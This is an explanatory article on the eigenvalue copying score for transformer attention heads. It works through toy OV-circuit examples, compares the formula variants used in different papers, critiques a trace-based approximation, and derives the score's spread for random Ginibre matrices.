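# The eigenvalue copying score for attention heads and its random-matrix baseline

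## What does an attention head write, and why look at eigenvalues?

The eigenvalue copying score is a number between −1 and +1 that summarises the output of one attention head, a component of the transformer networks behind today's language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's weights what it computes, take a score near +1 as a sign that the head copies. A head copies if, when it attends to a word earlier in the text, it makes that word more likely to come next. They take a score near −1 as a sign that the head makes the word less likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the score in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) for toy models of one and two layers.

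### From tokens to logits

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get the probability that each token comes next, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, the odds between them are $e^3$, about 20 to 1.

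Between the tokens and the logits lies the residual stream, a vector of length $d_{\text{model}}$ that the model holds at every position. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column per token and supplies the starting vector. Each layer then reads from the vector and adds its own output to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the step for layer $l$ as

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{MHA}(x^l) + \text{FFN}\big(x^l + \text{MHA}(x^l)\big),$$

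where MHA is the output of the layer's attention heads and FFN that of its feed-forward network (also known as an MLP), which works on each position separately. At the top, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row per token, turns the final vector into logits.

Layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. $W_U$ is linear, so the logits are also a sum, and the term from a single head shows which tokens' logits that head raised and which it lowered. Real models complicate this by normalising the vector before each read. Elhage and colleagues absorb most of the normalisation into neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a scale factor that varies with position. This factor is positive, so it changes the size of a head's effect on a token's logit but not its sign.

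### Where a head attends and what it writes

Attention carries information from one position to another. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream independently of the rest. For one head, the calculation at a destination position $i$ starts with the matrix $W_V$, which compresses the residual vector $x_j$ at each available position $j$ into a much shorter value vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The head averages the value vectors using attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are never negative and sum to one. Then the matrix $W_O$ expands the average back to length $d_{\text{model}}$. On one line:

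$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

The second equality holds because each $A_{ij}$ is a single number and can be moved outside the matrix product. This equality also separates the head into two parts. The attention weights, which come from a separate pair of matrices (the query and key weights, or QK circuit), determine where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the bare OV (output-value) matrix, determines what the head writes when it attends there.

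*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the roles of the QK and OV circuits with a text where "Aunt Sally" has already appeared and "Aunt" comes up again. The QK circuit matches the new "Aunt" with the old one and directs attention to the word that followed it, "Sally". The OV circuit then reads the information at "Sally" and writes it into the residual stream at the current position.

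The split causes mistakes, which Elhage and colleagues found in their trained models. Suppose a head attends to "keep" and raises the logits of both "mind" (for "keep … in mind") and "bay" (for "keep … at bay"). What it writes depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

The bare OV matrix is $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$, but its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$ because its output is computed from the value vector, which has only $d_{\text{head}}$ entries. In most of the 2021 models, that limit was 64, in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Texts that treat residual vectors as rows, such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), write this matrix as $W_V W_O$. With column vectors, as in the equation above, $W_V W_O$ is a different, much smaller matrix.

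### The full OV circuit for three tokens

The bare matrix maps residual vectors to residual vectors, which nobody can read directly. Putting the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a map from tokens to logits, the full OV circuit:

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E .$$

The matrix's columns correspond to attended tokens and its rows to output tokens. Ignoring normalisation, column $i$ lists the logits that the head adds at any position that attends to token $i$, as *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains for a closely related matrix.

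A vocabulary of three tokens, "he", "she" and "the", is enough to see the parts working. The numbers here are invented. Let the stream have three coordinates, standing for gender, for being an article and for being a pronoun, and let the head have $d_{\text{head}} = 2$:

$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

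Follow the token "he" through. Its embedding is the first column of $W_E$, $(1, 0, 1)$. $W_V$ keeps the first two coordinates, $(1, 0)$, and drops the pronoun coordinate. $W_O$ doubles the gender part and writes $(2, 0, 0)$ into the stream. Multiplying by $W_U$ gives +2 for "he", −2 for "she" and 0 for "the". The other two tokens go the same way, and the three results side by side make up the circuit:

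$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0 \\ -2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the head puts three quarters of its attention on "he" and one quarter on "the", it adds the two columns in those proportions, which gives 1.5 for "he", −1.5 for "she" and −0.25 for "the". The gap of 3 between the pronouns multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 20.

Each diagonal entry of $M$ gives a token's effect on its own logit, and each off-diagonal entry gives its effect on another token's logit. Off-diagonal entries can encode real regularities of text. In a small character-level model described in the LessWrong post *An induction head in disguise*, one head's circuit had a positive entry of 0.556 from the opening bracket to the closing bracket. This looks like the beginnings of bracket grammar, though the head attended to the latest bracket whether or not that bracket still needed closing. $M$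 gives what a head would write if it attended to a token, and the QK circuit determines whether the head attends to that token when doing so is useful.

$M$ also covers only the direct route, in which the head reads a token's embedding straight from $W_E$. In a one-layer model without MLPs, this route accounts for the head's entire effect on the logits (position information enters only the attention weights in the 2021 models). In a deeper model, the vector at the attended position also contains what earlier layers have added.

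### Eigenvectors, eigenvalues and the trace

An eigenvector of a square matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. The factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, and a negative $\lambda$ reverses the vector's direction. In the full OV circuit, the inputs and outputs of $M$ are indexed by the same list of tokens, so an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens that, when attended to, changes those tokens' logits in the same proportions.

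In the example, $v = (1, -1, 0)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, since $Mv = (4, -4, 0)$. Attention weights can't be negative, so $v$ represents the difference between attending to "he" and attending to "she", which the head turns into a larger difference between their logits. The vector $(0, 0, 1)$, which is "the" by itself, has eigenvalue −1. The vector $(1, 1, 0)$ has eigenvalue 0 because "he" and "she" share only the pronoun coordinate, which $W_V$ discards.

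Elhage and colleagues proposed this interpretation of positive eigenvalues. They wrote that, very roughly, one can picture a set of tokens that raise one another's probability, such as plural words, tokens with a given first letter, or variants of one word with different capitalization and spacing. Since eigenvectors usually have both positive and negative entries, it is more accurate to picture two sets, such as male and female words, where each token raises the probability of tokens in its own set and lowers the probability of tokens in the other.

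A negative eigenvalue reverses the signs, so the combination lowers its own logits. The 2021 paper's discussion of copying explains only the positive case. Elsewhere, the paper mentions heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in the bare OV matrix, and suggests that such heads may delete information from the residual stream. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, another LessWrong post, hypothesises that the largest negative eigenvalues of one head's OV matrix, all of size close to 1, turn a word's representation into that of its opposite.

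The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Here the diagonal entries sum to $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$, and the eigenvalues sum to $4 - 1 + 0 = 3$. The sum of $M$'s eigenvalues is therefore the total, over the whole vocabulary, of each token's effect on its own logit.

Not every real matrix has a full set of real eigenvalues. Take a second invented head on the same three tokens:

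$$M' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Attending to "he" raises "she" and lowers "the"; attending to "she" raises "the" and lowers "he"; attending to "the" raises "he" and lowers "she". Attending to a token therefore raises the next one in a circle and has no effect on the token itself. Applying $M'$ to $(1, -1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1, -2)$, which is perpendicular to the original vector and $\sqrt{3}$ times as long. Applying it again gives $(-3, 3, 0)$, the original vector reversed and three times as long. So $M'$ rotates the vector by a quarter turn each time, and its eigenvalues are 0 and $\pm\sqrt{3}\,i$.

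Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, $\alpha + \beta i$ and $\alpha - \beta i$. The textbook chapter *Complex Eigenvalues* shows that, in suitable coordinates, each pair rotates a plane and stretches it by $\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}$. (In the original coordinates, the rotation may follow an ellipse.) The explanatory note *Circle Math* works out that the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvector span this plane. The angle of rotation is the eigenvalue's angle in the complex plane.

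*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) later applied this reading to attention heads. It reported a pair of eigenvalues of about $2.3 \pm 1.6i$ in one head's QK circuit and interpreted the pair as amplification with some rotation. The formula above gives a stretch of 2.8 and a turn of about 35 degrees. In the OV circuit of another head in the paper's one-layer models, half the eigenvalues were real and positive, and the other half were complex with negative real parts.

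In the sum of the eigenvalues, the imaginary parts of a conjugate pair cancel, leaving $2\alpha$. A turn of less than 90 degrees therefore adds to the sum, because the output still points partly along the input, and a turn of more than 90 degrees subtracts from it. The 90-degree turn of $M'$ adds nothing, which is consistent with the zeros on its diagonal.

### Why a single number?

A table of nine entries is easy to read in full, but a realistic vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a single head's $M$ about 2.5 billion entries, and a layer of twelve heads about 30 billion. Elhage and colleagues searched such matrices for their largest entries and found that most heads in their one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, including some unusual forms of it. For example, the tokeniser stores "Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits it into "R" and "alph" without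 the space. At a bare "R", some heads attended back to the whole name and predicted "alph". However, a list of the largest entries omits nearly all of the matrix.

The QK side of a head is easier to inspect than the OV side, since one can plot its attention pattern over a text. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit "the opaque half" because a value vector is a dense list of numbers, and nothing in training makes any one of them correspond to something a person can name.

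But the billions of entries cannot all be independent. In a head with $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ and $d_{\text{model}} = 768$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ together hold 98,304 numbers, and $M$ has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. Copying looked like the easiest behaviour to summarise briefly, because it amounts to mapping a vector to itself, and $M$ maps an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue to a positive multiple of itself. The copying score reduces the eigenvalues to one number by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. For the "he" and "she" head, the score is $3/5$.

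Copying is hard to define precisely. In models slightly larger than those in the paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that picked up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helped the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms. Such a head does not repeat a particular token, but it does seem to copy something. They also considered looking directly at the diagonal of $M$, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or how often its own logit is among the few it raises most. They kept the eigenvalue statistic as a working choice because it agreed with these alternatives and with their inspection of the matrices by hand, but they did not claim it was the best measure.

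## How is the copying score calculated?

Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of a head's full OV circuit, or of its bare OV matrix, with repeated eigenvalues listed as often as they occur. The copying score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}, \qquad |\alpha + \beta i| = \sqrt{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}.$$

The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, computes this ratio for both matrices and calls it "a bit of a hack" that seems to work well in practice.

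A hypothetical head has four nonzero eigenvalues: $4$, $1+2i$, $1-2i$ and $-1$. They sum to 5. Their absolute values are 4, $\sqrt5$, $\sqrt5$ and 1, which sum to 9.47, so $s = 5/9.47 = 0.53$.

The numerator is the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, so only the denominator requires finding the eigenvalues. For the pair $1 \pm 2i$, the imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, and the pair contributes 2. In the denominator it contributes $2\sqrt5 \approx 4.47$. If both eigenvalues had been 1, the score would have been $5/7 \approx 0.71$. Rotation moves both positive and negative scores towards zero because the imaginary parts increase the denominator without changing the numerator.

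Another way to write the score makes its range obvious. If $\theta_i$ is the angle of $\lambda_i$ in the complex plane, the real part of $\lambda_i$ is $|\lambda_i|\cos\theta_i$, and since the imaginary parts cancel,

$$s = \frac{\sum_i |\lambda_i| \cos\theta_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

So $s$ is an average of cosines in which larger eigenvalues get more weight. In the example, the angles are 0, 63, −63 and 180 degrees, with cosines 1, 0.45, 0.45 and −1. The score always lies between −1 and +1, and it reaches +1 only if every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive. A score of zero is ambiguous because it can come from eigenvalues of $1$ and $-1$, which amplify one direction and reverse another, or from $i$ and $-i$, which only rotate.

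The score also ignores the overall size of what the head writes. Doubling $W_O$ doubles every eigenvalue, and the factor of 2 cancels. A head that shifts logits by a hundredth can have the same score as a head that shifts them by ten, so a score of 0.9 is no evidence that a head matters to the model's predictions. (A negative factor flips the sign of $s$ and leaves its size alone.)

The score can be undefined even for a head that affects the output. Suppose a head raises the logit for "she" whenever it attends to "he" and has no other effect. Its matrix has a single nonzero entry, which is off the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the formula gives 0/0.

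### Five numbers from the same eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues describe their statistic in words, as "eigenvalue positivity", and later papers have defined it with formulas that can give different scores. The table shows the scores under the main formulas for the invented head and for a second one with eigenvalues $10, -1, -1, -1$.

| Quantity | $4,\ 1\pm2i,\ -1$ | $10,\ -1,\ -1,\ -1$ |
|---|---|---|
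| Copying score $s$ | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Share of eigenvalues with positive real part | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Share of total absolute value held by those eigenvalues | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Positive real parts over total absolute value | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Strictly real, positive eigenvalues over total absolute value | 0.42 | 0.77 |

The third, fourth and fifth rows are versions of a positive-mass fraction, which divides the positive part of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values and runs from 0 to 1. For the first head, they are $(4 + 2\sqrt5)/9.47$, $(4+1+1)/9.47$ and $4/9.47$ respectively. Below, "positive-mass fraction" means the fourth row unless another version is named. The three versions agree for the second head because its eigenvalues are all real. They can differ widely when some eigenvalues are complex, as they do for the first head, where they range from 0.42 to 0.89.

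Let $P$ be the fourth-row quantity and $N$ the corresponding fraction for negative real parts. Then $s = P - N$ always, but $P + N = 1$ only when all the eigenvalues are real. In that case $s = 2P - 1$, so a positive-mass fraction of 0.6 corresponds to a copying score of just 0.2. The conversion fails when some eigenvalues are complex. For the first head, it would turn $s = 0.53$ into $P = 0.76$, but the true value is 0.63. A reader who has only the published number therefore can't convert it from one variant to another. The variants also give different scores for a random matrix.

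The two heads have almost the same copying score, yet most of the first head's eigenvalues have positive real parts and most of the second's have negative real parts. Counting treats all eigenvalues equally, however small, while the copying score and the positive-mass fractions weight each one by its size.

A paper's name for its score doesn't reliably indicate which of these quantities it computed. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* gives the correct formula for $s$ but mislabels the result as the "fraction of positive eigenvalues". It reports values of −0.06 and −0.65 for the QK circuits of its two heads, and a fraction of a set can't be negative. The eigenvalues it lists for the first head, about $-5.2$ and $2.3 \pm 1.6i$, confirm that the reported value is $s$. Their sum is −0.6 and their absolute values sum to 10.8, so the ratio is −0.06. Two of the three eigenvalues have positive real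 parts, so the fraction would be about 0.67.

Bhargav and Gu (2024) use the same formula in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, where they call it the "eigenvalue score" and state that the bars mean the complex absolute value. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) attribute a different statistic to the 2021 paper in *ReDeEP*, which is about detecting false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents. They describe the statistic as the number of positive real eigenvalues in one appendix and as the proportion of positive eigenvalues in the next. For the first invented head, the number is 1, and the proportion is either 0.25 or 0.75, depending on whether the pair $1 \pm 2i$ counts as positive.

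Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, applies a positive-mass fraction to the QK side of attention heads, with the formula $\sum|\lambda^+| / \sum|\lambda|$. That notation alone fits both the third and the fifth row of the table. Li pairs the fraction with an imaginary share, the sum of the absolute imaginary parts divided by the sum of absolute values, which measures how much of the spectrum is rotation. The imaginary share distinguishes between spectra that have a score of zero, since it is 0 for eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$ and 1 for $i$ and $-i$. For the first invented head it is $4/9.47 = 0.42$.

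### From 50,000 rows to 64

Most researchers could not compute the eigenvalues of $M$ directly, but a short piece of algebra makes this unnecessary. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 heads and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each head's $M$ takes about 10 gigabytes to store in single precision. The computation needed to find all its eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of rows.

Let $A$ be a tall matrix and $B$ a wide one, so that $AB$ is large and $BA$ is small. Suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ with $v \neq 0$ and $\lambda \neq 0$, and set $w = Bv$. This $w$ can't be zero, because then $ABv$ would be zero and so would $\lambda v$. Now apply the small matrix:

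$$BA\,w = B(ABv) = B(\lambda v) = \lambda w .$$

So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$. The same argument with $A$ and $B$ swapped proves the converse, so $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

The score adds eigenvalues up, so it also matters that each one occurs equally often on both sides. To see this, multiply out both sides of

$$\begin{pmatrix} AB & 0 \\ B & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} I & A \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} I & A \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ B & BA \end{pmatrix}.$$

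Each side equals $\begin{pmatrix} AB & ABA \\ B & BA \end{pmatrix}$. The matrix that appears on both sides is invertible, so the other two matrices represent the same linear map in different coordinates and have the same eigenvalues, including repetitions. These eigenvalues are those of $AB$ plus some zeros, and also those of $BA$ plus some zeros. The zeros don't change either sum in $s$.

The full circuit is $M = AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$. Swapping the factors gives the core matrix $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and columns. For the bare matrix, the core is $W_V W_O$. Elhage and colleagues recommend this swap in their technical appendix, and more generally recommend splitting a chain of matrices at its narrowest point.

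The "he" and "she" head from the previous section makes a quick check. Its embedding and unembedding multiply to

$$W_E W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V W_E W_U W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The core matrix has the same eigenvalues as the $3\times3$ circuit, 4 and −1, but without the zero, so the score is still $3/5$. The bare matrix of the same head has a core with 2 and −1 on the diagonal and scores only $1/3$, so a reported score means little unless the matrix is specified.

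In pseudocode, the whole calculation for one head is:

```
input: W_E (d_model × n_vocab)    W_V (d_head × d_model)
       W_O (d_model × d_head)     W_U (n_vocab × d_model)

1.  B      = W_V · W_E             # d_head × n_vocab
2.  A      = W_U · W_O             # n_vocab × d_head
3.  C      = B · A                 # core matrix, d_head × d_head
4.  lam    = eigenvalues(C)        # d_head complex numbers
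5.  top    = sum of real parts of lam
6.  bottom = sum of absolute values of lam
7.  if bottom is zero up to rounding: stop, score undefined
8.  return top / bottom

for the bare OV matrix, replace steps 1–3 with  C = W_V · W_O
```

Step 5 takes real parts because rounding leaves a tiny imaginary part that exact arithmetic would not. When scoring every head in a model, computing $W_E W_U$ once and reusing it saves more work, because the core matrix depends on the vocabulary only through that product. Using its class for factored matrices, TransformerLens scores the full circuits of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in a few seconds. If $w$ is an eigenvector of the core with a nonzero eigenvalue, then $Aw$ is the matching eigenvector of $M$. It has one entry per token, and its largest entries show which tokens it groups together.

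Variants of the score that count eigenvalues must leave out the zeros. In exact arithmetic, the full circuit of a head in GPT-2 small has at least 50,193 zero eigenvalues, but a computer returns them as tiny numbers with arbitrary signs. The TransformerLens notebook shows the effect with a random $5\times5$ matrix of rank 2. Calculating the eigenvalues directly gives −6.29, 2.31 and three values smaller than a millionth in magnitude, one of them positive. Two of the five eigenvalues are then positive, compared with one of two when the factored calculation drops the tiny values. The copying score hardly changes because those values are so small. *An induction head in disguise* instead sorts the eigenvalues by size and keeps only the 64 largest, to match the rank of its heads.

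The core can be larger than the full circuit. Bhargav and Gu trained a model on vectors with 40 entries in place of tokens and gave its heads 64 dimensions. A full circuit in that model is $40 \times 40$ while the core is $64 \times 64$, so it makes sense to use the full circuit directly.

The notebook computes eigenvalues in single precision, while Li does all such calculations in double precision. Double precision is safer because rounding errors can move the eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix (one whose eigenvectors are not mutually orthogonal) much further than those of a normal matrix.

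The swap from $AB$ to $BA$ is safe for eigenvalues and the trace, and for little else. Elhage and colleagues found this out after publication. Their library had applied the same swap to the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the error distorted a diagram of how strongly heads in the second layer read from heads in the first. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than the original had. Two tiny matrices are enough to see why the swap fails there. With

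$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = 0,$$

the large product has norm 1 and the small one has norm 0, although neither has a nonzero eigenvalue.

### An approximation that loses the sign

Sun and colleagues wanted copying scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta. They judged that finding the eigenvalues of such large matrices would take too much computation, so they designed a substitute that starts from the trace of $M$. They take a positive trace to suggest that more eigenvalues are positive than negative, a negative trace to suggest the opposite, and a trace near zero to suggest roughly equal numbers of each.

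The second invented head shows that this isn't true in general. Its eigenvalues $10, -1, -1, -1$ have a trace of 7, but three of the four are negative. The trace has the same sign as the copying score, because the score's denominator is never negative, but it doesn't determine whether most of the eigenvalues are positive, which is what Sun and colleagues set out to estimate.

Their next step uses the Gershgorin circle theorem. For each row $i$ of a matrix with entries $a_{ij}$, draw a disk in the complex plane centred on the diagonal entry $a_{ii}$, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row:

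$$D_i = \Big\{ z : |z - a_{ii}| \le \sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}| \Big\}.$$

Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of the disks. For the "he" and "she" head, the first two rows both give a disk that spans 0 to 4 on the real line, and the third gives the single point −1. The eigenvalues 4, 0 and −1 all lie in these disks.

The disks are far less informative for a realistic vocabulary. Suppose each token raises its own logit by 1 and changes each of 50,000 others by an average of only 0.001 in absolute value. The radius is then 50, and a disk centred on 1 stretches from −49 to 51, so the eigenvalues inside it could be positive or negative.

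Sun and colleagues collect boundary points from the disks and count the outliers, defined in the standard way as points more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third. They then rank the heads from fewest outliers to most, rank them again from the largest absolute value of the trace to the smallest, and add each head's two ranks.

Taking the absolute value of the trace undoes the first step, because a head and its exact opposite get the same ranks. Replacing a head's $M$ with $-M$ makes the head lower, by the same amount, everything it used to raise. The trace changes sign, but its absolute value stays the same. The disks, quartiles and cut-offs are all mirrored about zero, so the number of outliers doesn't change either. The trace is also not normalized, so a head can rank higher just by writing larger numbers.

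This weakens the paper's account of what its "copying heads" do. Sun and colleagues found that disrupting the attention of the 32 top-ranked heads affected the model's loss significantly more than disrupting comparable heads in the same layers. That is good evidence that the selected heads matter, but it doesn't show how many of them copy, because a strongly suppressing head could rank just as high.

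The approximation doesn't save computation either, because the radii depend on every entry of the vocabulary-sized $M$, while the exact score needs only the eigenvalues of the small core matrix.

### Changes that leave the score alone

Papers use different notations for the same head, but several of the differences don't affect $s$. One is the choice between row and column vectors. TransformerLens multiplies row vectors from the left, so its full circuit is $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, with each matrix the transpose of its counterpart here. The product is $M^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues as $M$ because $\det(M^\top - \lambda I) = \det(M - \lambda I)$. Another common mistake is to compute $W_V W_O$ where the column convention calls for $W_O W_V$. This gives a matrix of the wrong size but, by the reduction to the core, doesn't change the score.

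Rotating the residual stream makes no difference either. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream's coordinates have no meaning of their own, so one could rotate all the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behaviour. If $R$ is the rotation, $W_E$ becomes $RW_E$, $W_V$ becomes $W_V R^{-1}$, $W_O$ becomes $RW_O$ and $W_U$ becomes $W_U R^{-1}$. In the full circuit, each $R^{-1}$ cancels with an $R$. The bare matrix $W_O W_V$ becomes $R\,W_O W_V R^{-1}$, which has different entries but the same eigenvalues.

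The third harmless change happens inside the head. For any invertible $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $G$,

$$(W_O G^{-1})(G W_V) = W_O W_V ,$$

so infinitely many pairs of weight matrices describe the same head. Li tested the equivalent change on the QK side with a random $G$. The eigenvalues moved by about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error, while the lengths of the columns in the separate weight matrices changed. Those lengths, and any other statistic that treats $W_V$ or $W_O$ in isolation, therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head. The copying score does not.

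Each of the three changes leaves the product as it was, transposes it, or applies a matrix on one side and its inverse on the other. A change to only one side, such as replacing $W_E$ with a different embedding matrix, has no inverse to cancel it, so it generally changes the score.

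## What score does a random matrix get?

Elhage and colleagues count positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying partly because they seem "improbable by default". The simplest default is a head whose weights are independent random numbers, as they are before training. In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues suggest real Ginibre matrices as the closest class with well-understood eigenvalues. These are square matrices with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and equal variance. Their eigenvalues are distributed symmetrically about zero, a surplus of them are exactly real, and the others tend not to lie close to the real line. An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, so it isn't a Ginibre matrix, but the eigenvalues of randomly initialised OV circuits appeared to follow the same pattern.

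The average score of a real Ginibre matrix $G$ is zero at every size, because $-G$ is exactly as likely as $G$ and has the opposite score. The same holds for a product of Gaussian matrices, because changing the sign of $W_O$ changes the sign of every eigenvalue. It is harder to find how far a single random head's score typically is from zero, because that depends on how large the eigenvalues are and how they spread over the complex plane.

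### The eigenvalues of one Gaussian matrix

Let $G$ be an $N \times N$ real Ginibre matrix whose entries have variance 1. As $N$ grows, the eigenvalues of $G/\sqrt N$ fill the unit disk in the complex plane evenly. This is Girko's circular law, which Edelman (1997) states for this case in *The Probability that a Random Real Gaussian Matrix has k Real Eigenvalues*. The eigenvalues of $G$ itself fill a disk of radius $\sqrt N$, with density $1/\pi$ per unit of area. For $N = 64$, the head dimension of GPT-2 small, the disk has radius 8.

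Random real matrices have some eigenvalues exactly on the real line, even though an even spread over a disk would put none there, since a line has no area. In a $2\times2$ matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, both eigenvalues are real whenever $(a-d)^2 + 4bc$ is at least zero, which happens about 71% of the time for Gaussian entries. Small changes to the entries usually leave real eigenvalues real, because complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so two real eigenvalues have to meet before they can leave the line.

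Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1993), in *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Matrix are Real?*, showed that the expected number of real eigenvalues approaches $\sqrt{2N/\pi}$ for large $N$, and that these eigenvalues spread evenly along the interval from $-\sqrt N$ to $\sqrt N$. For $N = 64$ the formula gives 6.4. A more accurate expansion appears in a review by Byun and Forrester (2023), *Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles II*:

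$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number real}] \approx \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi}}\left(1 - \frac{3}{8N}\right),$$

which gives 6.8 for $N = 64$ and 9.5 for $N = 128$. The variance is about 0.59 times the mean, so the standard deviation for $N = 64$ is 2. The number is always even when $N$ is even, and most matrices of this size have between 4 and 10 real eigenvalues.

A score of exactly +1 requires all the eigenvalues to be real. The same review gives the probability that they are all real as $2^{-N(N-1)/4}$, which is the 71% above for $N = 2$ and $2^{-1008}$ for $N = 64$.

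The repulsion shows up as a thinning of the complex eigenvalues on both sides of the real line. At height $y$ above the line, and away from the edge of the disk, their density for large $N$ is

$$\rho(y) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; y\, e^{2y^2}\, \mathrm{erfc}(\sqrt2\, y),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from zero. On the line itself the density is zero. It is about a fifth of the bulk value $1/\pi$ at $y = 0.1$, two thirds at $y = 0.5$ and 95% at $y = 2$. In a disk of radius 8, then, the thinned strip is narrow. Tarnowski (2021), in *Real spectra of large real asymmetric random matrices*, plots the eigenvalues of ten matrices with $N = 100$, and both effects are visible: a line of real eigenvalues and a gap on either side of it.

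The surplus and the gap balance. Integrating the shortfall over both sides of the line gives

$$2\int_0^\infty \Big(\frac1\pi - \rho(y)\Big)\,dy = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

which is exactly the density of real eigenvalues along the line. The picture is much the same as if some eigenvalues near the line had slid straight onto it. Such a move leaves the real part alone and, except close to the origin, barely changes the absolute value. So although the real eigenvalues are the most conspicuous feature of a plotted spectrum, they have very little influence on the copying score of a random matrix.

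### How wide is the spread of scores?

The numerator of $s$ is the trace, which for a Ginibre matrix is a sum of $N$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt N$.

The circular law gives the denominator. If the eigenvalues fill a disk of radius $\sqrt N$ evenly, a fraction $r^2/N$ of them lie within distance $r$ of the origin, and their average absolute value is

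$$\int_0^{\sqrt N} r \cdot \frac{2r}{N}\,dr = \frac23 \sqrt N .$$

There are $N$ eigenvalues, so their absolute values sum to about $\frac23 N^{3/2}$. Dividing,

$$\text{sd}(s) \approx \frac{\sqrt N}{\frac23 N^{3/2}} = \frac{3}{2N}.$$

For $N = 64$, the trace typically has a magnitude of about 8 and the denominator is about 341, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.023, compared with 0.012 for $N = 128$. The calculation treats the denominator as fixed, which is reasonable because it is a sum of many absolute values and its relative variation between matrices is small.

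This spread is much narrower than it would be if the eigenvalues were independent. Suppose the 64 eigenvalues were 32 conjugate pairs placed independently and uniformly in the disk. The real part of a random point in a disk of radius $R$ has variance $R^2/4 = 16$. Each pair would contribute twice its real part to the sum, with variance 64, so the 32 pairs together would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$. The actual standard deviation is 8 because eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other throughout the disk, so they spread more evenly than independent points and their real parts cancel better. Someone who assumed independence would expect random scores of around 0.13 and would dismiss a head with that score as noise, even though it is more than five actual standard deviations from the mean.

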